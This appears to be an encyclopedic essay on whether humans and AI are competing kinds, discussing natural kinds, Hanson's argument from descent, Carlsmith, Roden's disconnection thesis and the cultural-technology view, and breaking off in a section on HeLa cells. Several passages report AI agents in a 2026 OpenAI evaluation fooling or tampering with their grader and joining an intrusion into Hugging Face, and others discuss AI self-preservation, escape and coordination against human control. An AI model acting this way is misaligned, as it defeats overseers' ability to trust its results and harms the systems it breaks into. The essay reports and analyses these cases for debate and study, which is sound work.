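# Are Humans and AI Competing Kinds? Descent, Augmentation and Uploading

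## What it would mean for humans and AI to be competing kinds

To call humans and artificial intelligence (AI) competing kinds is to claim that they form two separate groups and that what one group gains, the other tends to lose. Neither claim is new. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler discussed machines as though they were a rising form of life, and supposed that they would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns that conjecture into a mathematical model.

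By late 2026, it was common to describe humans and AI as two sides. In November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and AI as "two distinct species", at least on the assumption that AI agents act to preserve themselves. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) notes that people from Silicon Valley to the Vatican are asking whether humans can control AI, and objects that the question takes for granted what a human is.

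Three things make it hard to separate humans and AI into two competing kinds. First, AI comes from people. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of human writing, and the economist Robin Hanson argues on that ground that AIs are humanity's descendants. Second, people can use drugs, genes, devices or software to change a living person's abilities. This is called augmentation, and a person with enough of it might resemble a machine more than they resemble their great-grandparents. Third, uploading would use software to reproduce the working of a particular person's brain. The result, called a brain emulation, would remember a human childhood but run in a data centre.

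In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) traced much of the confusion in the older debate about a technological "singularity", a break in history brought on by superintelligence, to people mixing up two scenarios. In one, people raise their own intelligence by merging with technology. In the other, separate machines overtake humanity, and only in this scenario are there two sides.

### Four ways to define a kind

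A kind is a class whose members belong together for a stated reason. The reason matters because anyone can make up a class. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts categories such as "dog", which allow many predictions about their members, with categories such as "round and green things", which allow hardly any. The categories "human" and "AI" need to be closer to "dog" in this respect to be useful in an argument about competition.

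The oldest reason for treating things as one kind is that they share an essential property, one that every member has and nothing outside the kind has. Gold's is its atomic structure, which also explains its melting point. The traditional candidate for humans is the ability to reason, but some children are born who will never reason, and they are still human. Making reason the essence would exclude them, while a language model that proves theorems might have a claim to be included. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why the search for essences fails in biology generally. Mutation and chance can remove any trait from some future member of a species, and separate species can evolve the same trait independently, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

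Biologists mostly classify living things by lineage instead, meaning a chain of ancestors and descendants along which features pass. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull concluded from this that a species is more like one long-lived organism than like a substance such as copper, which can occur anywhere and at any time. A species exists in a particular place and period, and a creature belongs to it by being connected to its other members. In the encyclopedia's example, a boy's best friend looks exactly like him but still isn't family. On this view, a factory-made android that matched a human being cell for cell would not be human, while a child who will never reason would be human by descent.

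In ordinary zoology too, classifying by resemblance and classifying by descent can produce different groups. As *Biological species* points out, the most recent common ancestor of all fish is also an ancestor of every land vertebrate, so biologists who classify strictly by descent no longer recognise fish as a group. How AI is classified by descent depends largely on what counts as descent. The philosopher David Roden uses "wide descent" for descent from humans by any route, whether biological, cultural or technical. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) includes artificial intelligences and uploaded minds among humanity's possible wide descendants, though no biologist would include either in *Homo sapiens*.

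A looser way of classifying by resemblance uses clusters of typical traits. On the philosopher Richard Boyd's account, members of a kind tend to share many features because some mechanism keeps those features together, but no single feature is required. Dogs mostly have four legs because they interbreed and develop in similar ways, but a three-legged dog is still a dog. This account is probably the best case for treating humans and present-day AI as different kinds, since different mechanisms produce their traits even where the traits look alike. For example, people can hold a conversation because they grew up in a body among other people, and a chatbot can because it was trained on text.

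A brain emulation would be a very hard case for the cluster account. It would share memories, jokes and fears with a human being, but its operator could copy it, pause it or run it at double speed, as with other software. It is not human by biological ancestry, though by wide descent it is about as close a relative as a machine could be. Whether it counts as human by typical traits depends on whether the list of traits is mostly about minds or mostly about bodies. Critics of Boyd make a related objection from nature, that a caterpillar and a butterfly can be the same animal despite having very different traits.

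People also define kinds by shared interests or political membership. A kind then consists of those who stand to gain or lose together, or those whom a community accepts as its own. Communities have often refused to accept people whose ancestry and traits nobody could dispute, and who are therefore human by the other three definitions. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter describes the philosopher Rosi Braidotti as speaking from the position of people whom the humanist idea of "man" left out. Herbrechter remarks that anyone who never counted as fully human is perhaps "posthuman" already, with no technology involved.

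Biologists manage with far more definitions of "species" than the four of "human" considered here. *Biological species* cites one count of 22 and a later one of 28. Having several definitions causes trouble only when someone switches between them mid-argument, for instance by showing that AI has a different ancestry and concluding that it must have different interests.

### What a vague boundary puts in doubt

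Cyborgs and uploads don't show that the distinction between humans and AI is empty. A shepherd is still a human and a spam filter still isn't, however one classifies an emulated shepherd. Borderline cases make a term vague, but nearly every useful term has some. Nobody can name the second at which day turns into night, yet two in the afternoon is certainly day and two in the morning is certainly night, as LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* observes in explaining what it calls the line-drawing fallacy. Edmund Burke made the same point in 1770, when he wrote that light and darkness are "upon the whole tolerably distinguishable" (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Burke on Definition*, 2009).

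Vagueness does undermine some narrower claims, such as the claim that humanity has an essence with a sharp boundary. Hull argued that new species nearly always form slowly, with no principled place to draw the line. Augmentation could be just as gradual. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons with electronic parts, one at a time. No single replacement seems enough to end her humanity, so it seems that no number of them could, even if the last one leaves only electronics. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version in which a child is still a child one day later and therefore, by repeated steps, still a child at a hundred.

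If a middle case is borderline in the strong sense, no measurement or argument could settle it, so two people who find they have been disputing such a case should both stop claiming to know the answer. A parliament may still need to draw a line. People can judge that line by how simple and useful it is and how little it changes ordinary speech, but not by whether it is the true one.

The comparison with day and night also raises a practical worry, because twilight is short in most places, while unclear cases between humans and AI could become the norm. If most people carried implants that did half their thinking, the distinction would be little help in working out who was competing with whom.

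Uploading raises a separate difficulty that is easily mistaken for vagueness. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" could follow the body or the memories, and nobody has had to choose between these rules because no such case has arisen. W. V. O. Quine, the American logician, thought that past usage fits either answer equally well. An emulation seems to be a case of this type. It is plainly human by some definitions and plainly not by others, whereas a half-augmented woman may be partway along a scale from human to machine. People can settle much of the dispute by saying which definition they mean, as long as they present it as a choice rather than a discovery.

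### What humans and AI could compete for

Two parties compete when one's gain of a limited resource, position or power leaves less for the other. When people talk about humans competing with AI, they tend to conflate three kinds of competition: for survival and reproduction, for income and resources, and for control of decisions.

For a biologist, competition concerns survival and reproduction. AI systems have no offspring, but Lo and Zhao argue that they meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies multiply a model by deploying it, or by distilling it, which means training a new model on its outputs. Training introduces variation, and the variants compete for computing power, capital and attention. In their analysis, an AI lineage consists of instances that share infrastructure and weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Its closest rivals are other AI lineages,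 and humans may lose heavily from that contest without competing in it.

Income and resources are different, because humans and machines can need the same ones. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* lists economic opportunities and computing power among the things they may compete for. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) adds that data centres take land and water that plants would use, as in the cornfields of Virginia, and water and energy that animals and people need. But data centres have owners and customers, so when one raises a town's electricity prices, residents are losing to other people at least as much as to a machine.

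OpenAI's statement is about control of decisions, which a group can lack even if it is numerous or wealthy. Chickens far outnumber humans but have no control over their own lives. A shareholder could grow rich from AI companies while losing any say in what those companies' systems do. So evidence that AI has raised incomes, or that the human population is stable, would not show whether humans are in control.

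Competitors can be of the same kind. Darwin held in *The Origin of Species* that the struggle for life is most severe between individuals and varieties of the same species, because they need the same food and the same places to live. Humans also fight over rank. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) mentions the wars, coups and poisonings among would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings. OpenAI's statement places people on one side and superintelligence on the other, but it considers AI through a commercial and a national lens as well as a human one. In the commercial and national lenses, the rivals are companies and countries.

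Different kinds do not have to compete. Species with very different niches, meaning the resources and conditions they live by, may not compete at all, according to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos. Ecology's competitive exclusion principle covers only a narrow case. According to Macmillan's *Summary of Chapter Concepts*, it holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely when the same resource limits both. Macmillan's *Competition Is a Negative Interaction in which Species Overlap* notes that most competing species do coexist, in part by dividing up what they use. Some species cannot live apart, and Gardels gives the example of the bacteria in the human gut, without which people would die. Whether humans and AI must compete therefore depends a lot on whether the same scarce resource limits both, and electricity is a likelier candidate than food.

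Competition does not require hostility. Ecologists distinguish interference competition, where animals actively keep each other from a resource, from exploitation competition, where each uses up what the other needs. Exploitation requires no ill will and no awareness that the other party exists. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, thinks that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute human emotions and drives to it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and finds nothing in the training of AI that would produce a desire to dominate, since developers select systems for usefulness and the systems turn out, if anything, slavish. This is a fair reply to films about robot uprisings but a poor one to the serious arguments, which, as Eden points out, hold that the danger is indifference.

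Selecting AI for usefulness is also less reassuring than it sounds. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nothing in this behaviour suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone, but they were not slavish. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition among developers favours systems that preserve themselves and gather resources.

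*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) compares human-AI coexistence to mutualism, the relation in which two species both benefit, and stresses that the benefit depends on incentives and surroundings. Lo and Zhao's model specifies more exactly what mutualism would take. In the model, an "aligned" AI instance spends some of its resources on serving humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. If the service helps humanity at large, every AI lineage shares the benefit but only the helpful one gives up resources, so selection should eliminate helpfulness. Breakdowns can prevent this. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once, and people do much of the repair. If people repair the helpful systems first, being helpful protects a lineage against such failures.

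The insurance has limits. Selection favours no alignment at all if people are too poor at judging which systems have been helpful, even when AI lineages cannot restore themselves. The same is true if AI lineages can do enough of their own repairs, however well people judge. Even when selection does favour some alignment, it may be too little for humans to survive. But if AI lineages depend wholly on humans for restoration, a shrinking human population weakens them too, so in the model they cannot drive human numbers to zero. These results assume, among other things, that self-directed AI activity harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. The model is useful for showing that the same two kinds could be partners or rivals, depending on whether either can manage without the other.

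### Transhumanism and the two posthumanisms

Three schools of thought have views on where the boundary of the human lies, and they use "posthuman" in different senses.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits. Nick Bostrom, its leading academic philosopher, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan or cognition, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Bostrom's description of a reader who has just turned 170 and feels stronger than ever. That reader is still as human as anyone by ancestry.

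Critical posthumanism is the view that "the human" was never sharply separate from animals and machines. Its main proponents include Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles, Braidotti and Stefan Herbrechter. They criticize the humanist picture of people as separate and exceptional, so they have little interest in forecasting a successor species. Hayles holds that humans are already posthuman, because people and computers now share the work of thinking and deciding.

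Roden's speculative posthumanism is the claim that descendants of humans could stop being human through technical change. In his view, they would do this by separating from the "Wide Human", the worldwide network of people and the things they depend on, including farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes, and not by losing some human essence. He doesn't say whether the change would be an improvement.

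The schools also disagree about competition, though mostly by implication. A transhumanist can answer the threat of a superior kind by proposing to join it. A critical posthumanist thinks the picture of two sides is mistaken, because humans and machines were never separate. That seems too quick, since people can depend on a network of machines and still lose their say over it, just as they can with an employer. Roden's test at least identifies when a rivalry between separate parties could begin, which is once some part of the network can function and reproduce on its own. In 2013 Roden judged that AI did not pass, since people had to build, maintain and power it. They still do, although Lo and Zhao's results give some reason to watch that dependence closely.

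### Four questions to ask of any case

Ancestry, traits, rivalry and loyalty can place the same thing in different groups, so it helps to ask about them separately. Where did it come from? What is it like? What does it compete for, and with whom? Which side does it take, and which side do others put it on? The answers to the two parts of that last question can differ. The question of sides also provokes the most anger, as in the quarrel between Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk over whether favouring one's own species is a prejudice.

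*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* includes the everyday case of an AI agent that buys concert tickets. A company trained the agent on human writing, so in the wide sense of descent it is related to everyone in the queue. Unlike them, it has no body, and its maker can run a thousand copies of it, though it shares their skill with language. It competes for seats on behalf of the person who sent it, against other buyers and their agents, but the fans who miss out will probably say they lost to the bots.

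## Language models trained on human writing

Language models have a better claim to human ancestry than any other machine, because developers make them almost entirely out of things people have written. A model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. A training program runs passages of text through the network, has it predict each next word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After enough training, the network can produce grammatical sentences and much of what people express in them, including facts, recipes, legal arguments, jokes and apologies. People then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Tens of thousands of employees do this rating, according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025).

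Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems. What a model learns this way need not resemble anything a person has written, so human writing may account for a smaller share of what models learn as this kind of training grows.

A language model inherits no genes, has no body to feed or protect, and was brought up by nobody. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a simple way to show how models differ from people. Narayanan would play rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let the model go first. Narayanan won every time, and when asked why, a model would say something like Narayanan must be good at reading robot minds. Those models are old now, but the example is still useful because they had learned how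 people talk after losing a game but not that both players have to move at once, which any child who has played rock-paper-scissors knows.

### Robin Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson thinks that the cultural inheritance is enough to make AIs humanity's descendants, and that it would therefore be a mistake to treat them as rivals. An AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and later an economist, Hanson made the case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, and defended its main term in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* The argument goes like this:

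1. Evolved creatures are usually wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their own descendants, even very different ones.
2. "Descendant" is a general term in Darwinian theory. It covers any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it, if the resemblance includes a tendency to cause more such things. Descent through DNA is a special case.
3. For at least ten thousand years, most of what people inherit that shapes their behaviour has come through culture.
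4. Developers are now passing this culture to AI, and AIs will pass it on to the AIs that they help to build.
5. Future AIs are therefore descendants of humanity, in the literal sense of the word.
6. They do not exist yet, so they are not coexisting rivals. Anyone whose instincts recommend fighting them is making what Hanson calls a "huge evolutionary mistake".

The phrase "mind children" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used it as the title of a 1988 book about robots that would carry on human culture without human biology. Hanson credits the idea to Moravec and to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Moravec was franker than Hanson about what would happen to humans. He expected them to fade away like aged parents while the machines went off to seek their fortunes.

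Hanson defends step 6 with an analogy. Suppose someone proposes that nobody should ever leave Earth, because space is so large that people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this is confused, because there are no space people yet. People alive today would be the ancestors of both groups, and ancestors have no general reason to be hostile to one set of their descendants. He allows that people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space might have some reason to object, and that once both groups exist, it "might make sense" for each to promote its own side. In the analogy, AIs are descendants who move into the space of possible minds, of which human minds are only one kind.

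### Is copying a culture a form of descent?

Hanson's readers complained that calling AIs descendants stretches the word. Hanson replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* by using it even more broadly. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants, though poor ones, since they share very few features with you and soon stop. An avalanche lasts longer, and a computer virus that could alter its own copies might last longer still. If your novel leads other people to write similar novels, both they and their books count as descendants too. Hanson thinks descendants differ in how much they deserve indulgence, and that the best ones inherit a lot from you, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely in many different circumstances.

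This justifies the word "descendant" but doesn't save the argument. If pebbles are descendants, then being a descendant has almost no bearing on how something should be treated, and the argument has to rest on Hanson's list of further qualities. One of these is doing little harm to the other descendants, and people who fear AI doubt that it will meet this condition. They think it could kill or impoverish everybody's grandchildren. Hanson thinks it probably won't, but this is a disagreement about how AI will behave, which can't be resolved by showing that AI descends from us.

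*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of ideas as things that replicate), objects that Hanson conflates different lineages. A person inherits both genes and the ideas that people copy from one another, and AI may continue the ideas without continuing the genes. On this view, people who protest against their replacement are not confused about evolution, since they are objecting to competition from another lineage. Such competition may have a precedent. The blogger thinks that ideas and genes already compete for people's time and money, and that birth rates have fallen in rich countries because ideas have been winning.

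Hanson could answer that genetic descent matters no more than other kinds, such as the passing on of ideas, and many teachers and adoptive parents would partly agree. But a woman can hope that both her ideas and her grandchildren outlive her, and an AI that carried on her ideas while displacing her grandchildren would be a mixed blessing.

It's also possible to know a culture without sharing it. A model that has learnt from a whole library can write convincingly as a pacifist or as a warlord. The Quillette essay includes friendship, law and liberty among the things developers are teaching AIs to express *and value*, but text alone teaches a model only to express them. Whether the model acts as though it values them depends mostly on later training, and a developer could train for something else.

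### Why a fact about selection should matter to anyone

Several of Hanson's readers asked why they should care whether AIs are descendants, even if AIs meet whatever definition Darwinian theory requires. Hanson writes that natural selection "just does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones, but natural selection is a process in which some things leave more copies than others, and it can't approve or disapprove of anything. Hardly anyone thinks contraception is a mistake just because people who use it leave fewer copies of their genes. One reader pointed out that people are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity because of what its members share, but rarely to descendants just because they are descendants.

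The argument works better as a way to discredit fear of AI. If people are afraid of AI only because evolution gave them a dread of powerful strangers, and AI is not a stranger, then their fear is poor evidence of danger. But evolved indulgence is no more reliable than evolved dread. A reed warbler, for example, will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. People who worry about AI also usually have reasons, and explaining where their fear came from does not answer those reasons.

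### Descendants that are already here

Step 6 has held up worst. In 2023 Hanson thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans at most job tasks, and a rivalry with them could seem as remote as one with space people. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that by November 2026 Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Humans and capable AIs now coexist, so by Hanson's own concession it might make sense for people to look after their side.

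Hanson could reply that the argument was only about future AIs, of which there will always be some. But that gives rather strange advice, since people could be as wary as they liked of today's model but would have to indulge the one it was helping to build.

A descendant can also be a coexisting rival. Most parents coexist with their children for decades, and a king's impatient adult son may be both his heir and his rival. Some descendants in biology also harm their ancestors' kind. So even if Hanson is entirely right about ancestry, whether AIs and humans compete remains an open question.

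The analogy with space doesn't fit very well either. Anyone's child could in principle emigrate to Mars, but could move to a different region of possible minds only if someone copied that child into software, a prospect Hanson has also written about. Hanson's exception for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in the new territory therefore seems to cover nearly every parent alive.

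### Carlsmith on "othering" AI

Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on the word "descendant". He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as alien in the way people have often treated foreigners. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of the accusation, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They expect AIs to be more likely than humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property. They also expect AIs to be more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless, and the stock example is a universe full of paperclips. Hanson rejects both expectations. If he is right, only partiality towards one's own group is left to explain the extra fear.

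Carlsmith agrees that people have a long history of mistaking difference for danger, but some differences are worth fearing. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, it's reasonable to keep your children away from him, and tolerance has never required otherwise. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson misjudges the people he criticises, most of whom have nothing against silicon and would readily care about a digital mind that could suffer.

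Hanson expects AI values to stay fairly human, because companies will design AIs to fill jobs that people fill now, and laws and reputations will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson reaches this conclusion much too quickly. He argues that a system can learn to do a job without acquiring the values of the people who used to do it, and that legal penalties work only while somebody is strong enough to impose them. It is unclear who could do so if AIs held most of the hard power. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, a company that wanted useful systems, tried to fool or tamper with their grading system, which is awkward for Hanson's argument.

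Hanson's point about future humans is harder to dismiss. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks competition and accident explain most of the change, with reasoned reflection playing only a small part. Such change will continue with or without AI, and people ten generations from now could easily have values that would appal people today. He therefore questions why we should be so particular about the values of machines.

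Carlsmith grants the premise for the sake of argument but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If humanity's biological descendants were also going to build a worthless world, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence them too, rather than a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson likes to ask whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible would be just as glad that nobody had steered history away from them. Asking whether the Greeks would have been glad, on reflection, is more informative. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and then he would have been glad that later people abolished it. But Hanson can't easily give this answer,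 because he has denied that reason had much to do with the change.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling whoever comes next. But choosing which sort of being to create is at least different from brainwashing one that already exists. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it towards one that will create Bill, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. AI training is a less clear case, as Carlsmith admits, because developers reshape a system that already exists.

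Carlsmith seems to have the stronger argument. Hanson is right that human ancestry doesn't guarantee good values in the far future, but it doesn't follow that AI and future humans are equally risky. To show that, he would also need his claim about AI values, which he argues for least.

Another lesson of the complaint about othering is that AIs need not form a single side. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because being clever gives them no common cause. AIs that rival companies build for different customers may also lack one. Cotra is less sure. She thinks that if AIs are very powerful and their goals go wrong in similar ways, they may coordinate against human control, and it would then be unwise to rely on some of them to restrain the others.

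### Roden's wide descent and disconnection

Roden also counts AIs among humanity's possible descendants, but he does not infer from this how friendly they would be or how people should treat them. His account has separate tests for where something came from and whether it is still part of the human world.

The Wide Human includes the biological species, which Roden calls narrowly human, along with objects, languages, legal codes and cities. Roden treats the whole system as a unit because people and their techniques have long shaped each other. Dairy farming, for example, favoured adults who could digest milk, so early herders unintentionally altered their descendants' bodies. People also rely on learned techniques such as long division to work with large numbers. Cities and financial markets, in turn, would stop without people to run them. A thing belongs to the Wide Human as long as it needs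 the system in order to keep functioning and contributes something to it.

The definition of wide descent has two clauses. The basic clause counts something as a wide descendant if it results from a technical process that some part of the Wide Human caused, whether that part was a person, a machine or a combination. The recursive clause also counts anything that results from a technical process caused by an existing wide descendant, so the definition applies again to its own results. If engineers build a robot, it qualifies by the basic clause. If that robot builds another, the second robot qualifies by the recursive clause, and so does the thousandth in the series, even if no person has been involved for centuries.

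None of these descendants has to be human. For Roden, a descendant stops being human when it disconnects, meaning that technical change has made it "feral", or able to function and replicate outside the human network. Anything that descends from a disconnected being is also posthuman. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can disconnect, where an agent is roughly a system that maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive. Without this requirement, every ruin and discarded phone would count as posthuman because it had lost its use.

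The bioethicist Nicholas Agar had proposed, more simply, that posthumans would be beings who could no longer interbreed with ordinary people. Roden rejects this because an inability to interbreed distinguishes species only among creatures that reproduce sexually. The proposal therefore gives no guidance about software.

On this account, a toothbrush is a wide descendant of humanity because a factory made it, and it is part of the Wide Human while somebody uses it. It will never disconnect. The example shows how little wide descent means by itself, which is a useful corrective to Hanson.

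A dairy cow depends on farmers and supplies them with milk, so it too belongs to the Wide Human, and it is a wide descendant if selective breeding counts as a technical process. Some herds of cattle have escaped and now live and breed without help. They aren't posthuman in Roden's sense, because they left the network through escape or neglect rather than technical alteration. But if a laboratory engineered a cow to thrive in places farmers couldn't reach, it would apparently be posthuman, since it would maintain itself and so count as an agent by the 2018 definition. That sounds absurd, but it shows that Roden is measuring independence rather than intelligence or danger.

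A present-day language model is a wide descendant under the basic clause, and also under the recursive clause if it has learnt from another model's output. It remains part of the Wide Human because it still depends on people, even though models can now work unattended for far longer than when Roden first wrote. Narayanan thinks that safety planning should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself. But an escaped model would still need people's computers and power, so it would not be fully independent.

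To maintain itself without people, an AI would need to run power stations and replace worn-out chips, and therefore to mine, refine and manufacture. Whether such an AI would have disconnected depends on which of Roden's formulations one uses. In 2013 he wrote that acquiring the *capacity* for independent functioning and replication was enough. In 2018 he described a posthuman as something that began in the Wide Human but "now acts outside of it". An AI that could manage alone but kept working for people would be posthuman only by the earlier wording. That wording is more useful for thinking about competition, because the ability to leave matters even when it isn't used, as it does for an employee bargaining with an employer. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, much depends on whether AI lineages can do their own repairs.

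Disconnection could happen gradually. Roden imagines beings that think in some format other than sentences and drift out of human society because ordinary people can't talk to them, while a few who can use both formats keep up contact. By 2018 he had come to think that his test gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, partly because a sufficiently strange agent might not be recognisable as one. This is a serious problem for a general theory of posthumans, but it matters less for the practical question about AI, because engineers could investigate whether a system would keep running after people stopped supplying it without first settling whether it is an agent.

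On this account, individuals can disconnect on their own, so one AI could do so while the others remained inside the Wide Human with people, cows and toothbrushes. The important boundary would then be between one AI and another, rather than between humans and AI as competing kinds.

Roden also draws the ethical conclusion that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, which is hard to accept. He argues that people have an interest in evaluating what their technology may lead to. But he thinks nobody can evaluate posthumans in advance, because what they are like would emerge from a process that people can't predict without letting it run. An obvious objection is that this could go disastrously wrong. Roden replies that a precautionary principle strict enough to forbid every uncertain long-term effect would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision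 to give one up. That is a good reply to a very strict principle, but a more moderate one could still rule out irreversible experiments, and creating an independent successor to humanity may well be one.

### Language models as cultural technology

Hanson, Carlsmith and Roden all assume that an AI could be an heir or a rival. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik think this picture is entirely wrong for large models. With the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, they class such models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use what other people know. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into a number that a buyer can act on without knowing any of them. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands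 of earlier applicants and on the people who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues regard the chatbot's apparent personality as a storytelling device, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit.

On their account, real agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs about it and devise new goals. They thought in 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from such agents and that more data and computing power would not change this difference. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

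If this is right, talk of humans against machines mostly disguises conflicts between people. Writers and publishers, for instance, need each other, but each would like a larger share of the money. A company that has trained a model on nearly everything on the internet is in a strong position against the people who wrote it. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, or storage silos, could mix good grain with bad until the blend only just qualified for a better grade. The owners gained at the farmers' expense, and the farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to campaign against a system that looked so technical.

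Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor set out a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their view has become one of the standard positions in the public debate. Narayanan appeared on *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show about whether AI is an alien mind, even a new species, or something more normal.

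Much of their case is that a new AI ability should affect the economy slowly, because companies first have to design products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects to inferring continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then inferring from that continuity that AI is normal. The objection seems fair, since things that aren't technologies can also spread slowly, as invasive species sometimes do over decades.

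The work of AI agents in 2026 is stronger evidence against the claim that models only give people access to what other people know. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement with several colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They noted that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had added measures against cheating after an earlier attempt, and that its account mentioned no check on whether the agents had copied code from the many student projects online. They still thought the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearer evidence against the claim, because there was no existing proof to copy.

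The cultural view can accommodate some of this. Markets also produce prices that nobody knew beforehand, and Farrell and colleagues expected models to help people find patterns that no one had noticed. Alpöge's part in the proof fits their picture of people working with a powerful tool. It's much harder to maintain that these systems don't act on the world, since the OpenAI agents that took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face plainly did, whether or not they had goals of their own.

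Being a technology also doesn't prevent something from being a party to a conflict. Farrell and colleagues warn against mistaking states and companies for agents, yet states fight wars and companies drive each other out of business. A farmer could lose his land to a railway company even if the company was a device for processing information. The cultural view explains well where a model's abilities come from, and it is a useful reminder to ask which people are profiting, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't become a rival.

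Narayanan has named specific developments that would change his mind. In 2025 he told Cotra that a general-purpose personal assistant that worked well out of the box within a year or two would be "a big shift". He would also change his views substantially if AI companies began giving their own systems broad authority, such as over purchasing or leading teams. Both tests are mainly about how quickly AI will affect the world, and a personal assistant could be excellent without being a rival to anyone. Narayanan (2026) later added a qualification that is more relevant to the question of heirs and rivals. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Each new system would then be a wide descendant under Roden's recursive clause, and people would be less and less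 involved in making it.

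## Cancer cells and Neanderthals: relatives that became rivals

In biology, relatives often become rivals, which weakens Hanson's argument from descent. The HeLa cells that grow in medical laboratories descend from one woman, and a contagious cancer of dogs descends from one dog. Neanderthals and modern humans shared ancestors and had children together, yet only modern humans survive as a population.

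### HeLa cells

In February 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took a sample of the tumour in Henrietta Lacks's cervix without asking her permission. Lacks was a 30-year-old mother of five. George Gey's laboratory there put some of the cells in a dish with nutrients. Earlier cultures of human cells had died within days, but these cells doubled about once a day and kept dividing. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *HeLa Cell Line*, they multiplied twenty times as fast as Lacks's healthy cells. Lacks died that October. Her cells became the first human cell line, a population of cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely, and by 2013 researchers had used them in more than 70,000 publications.

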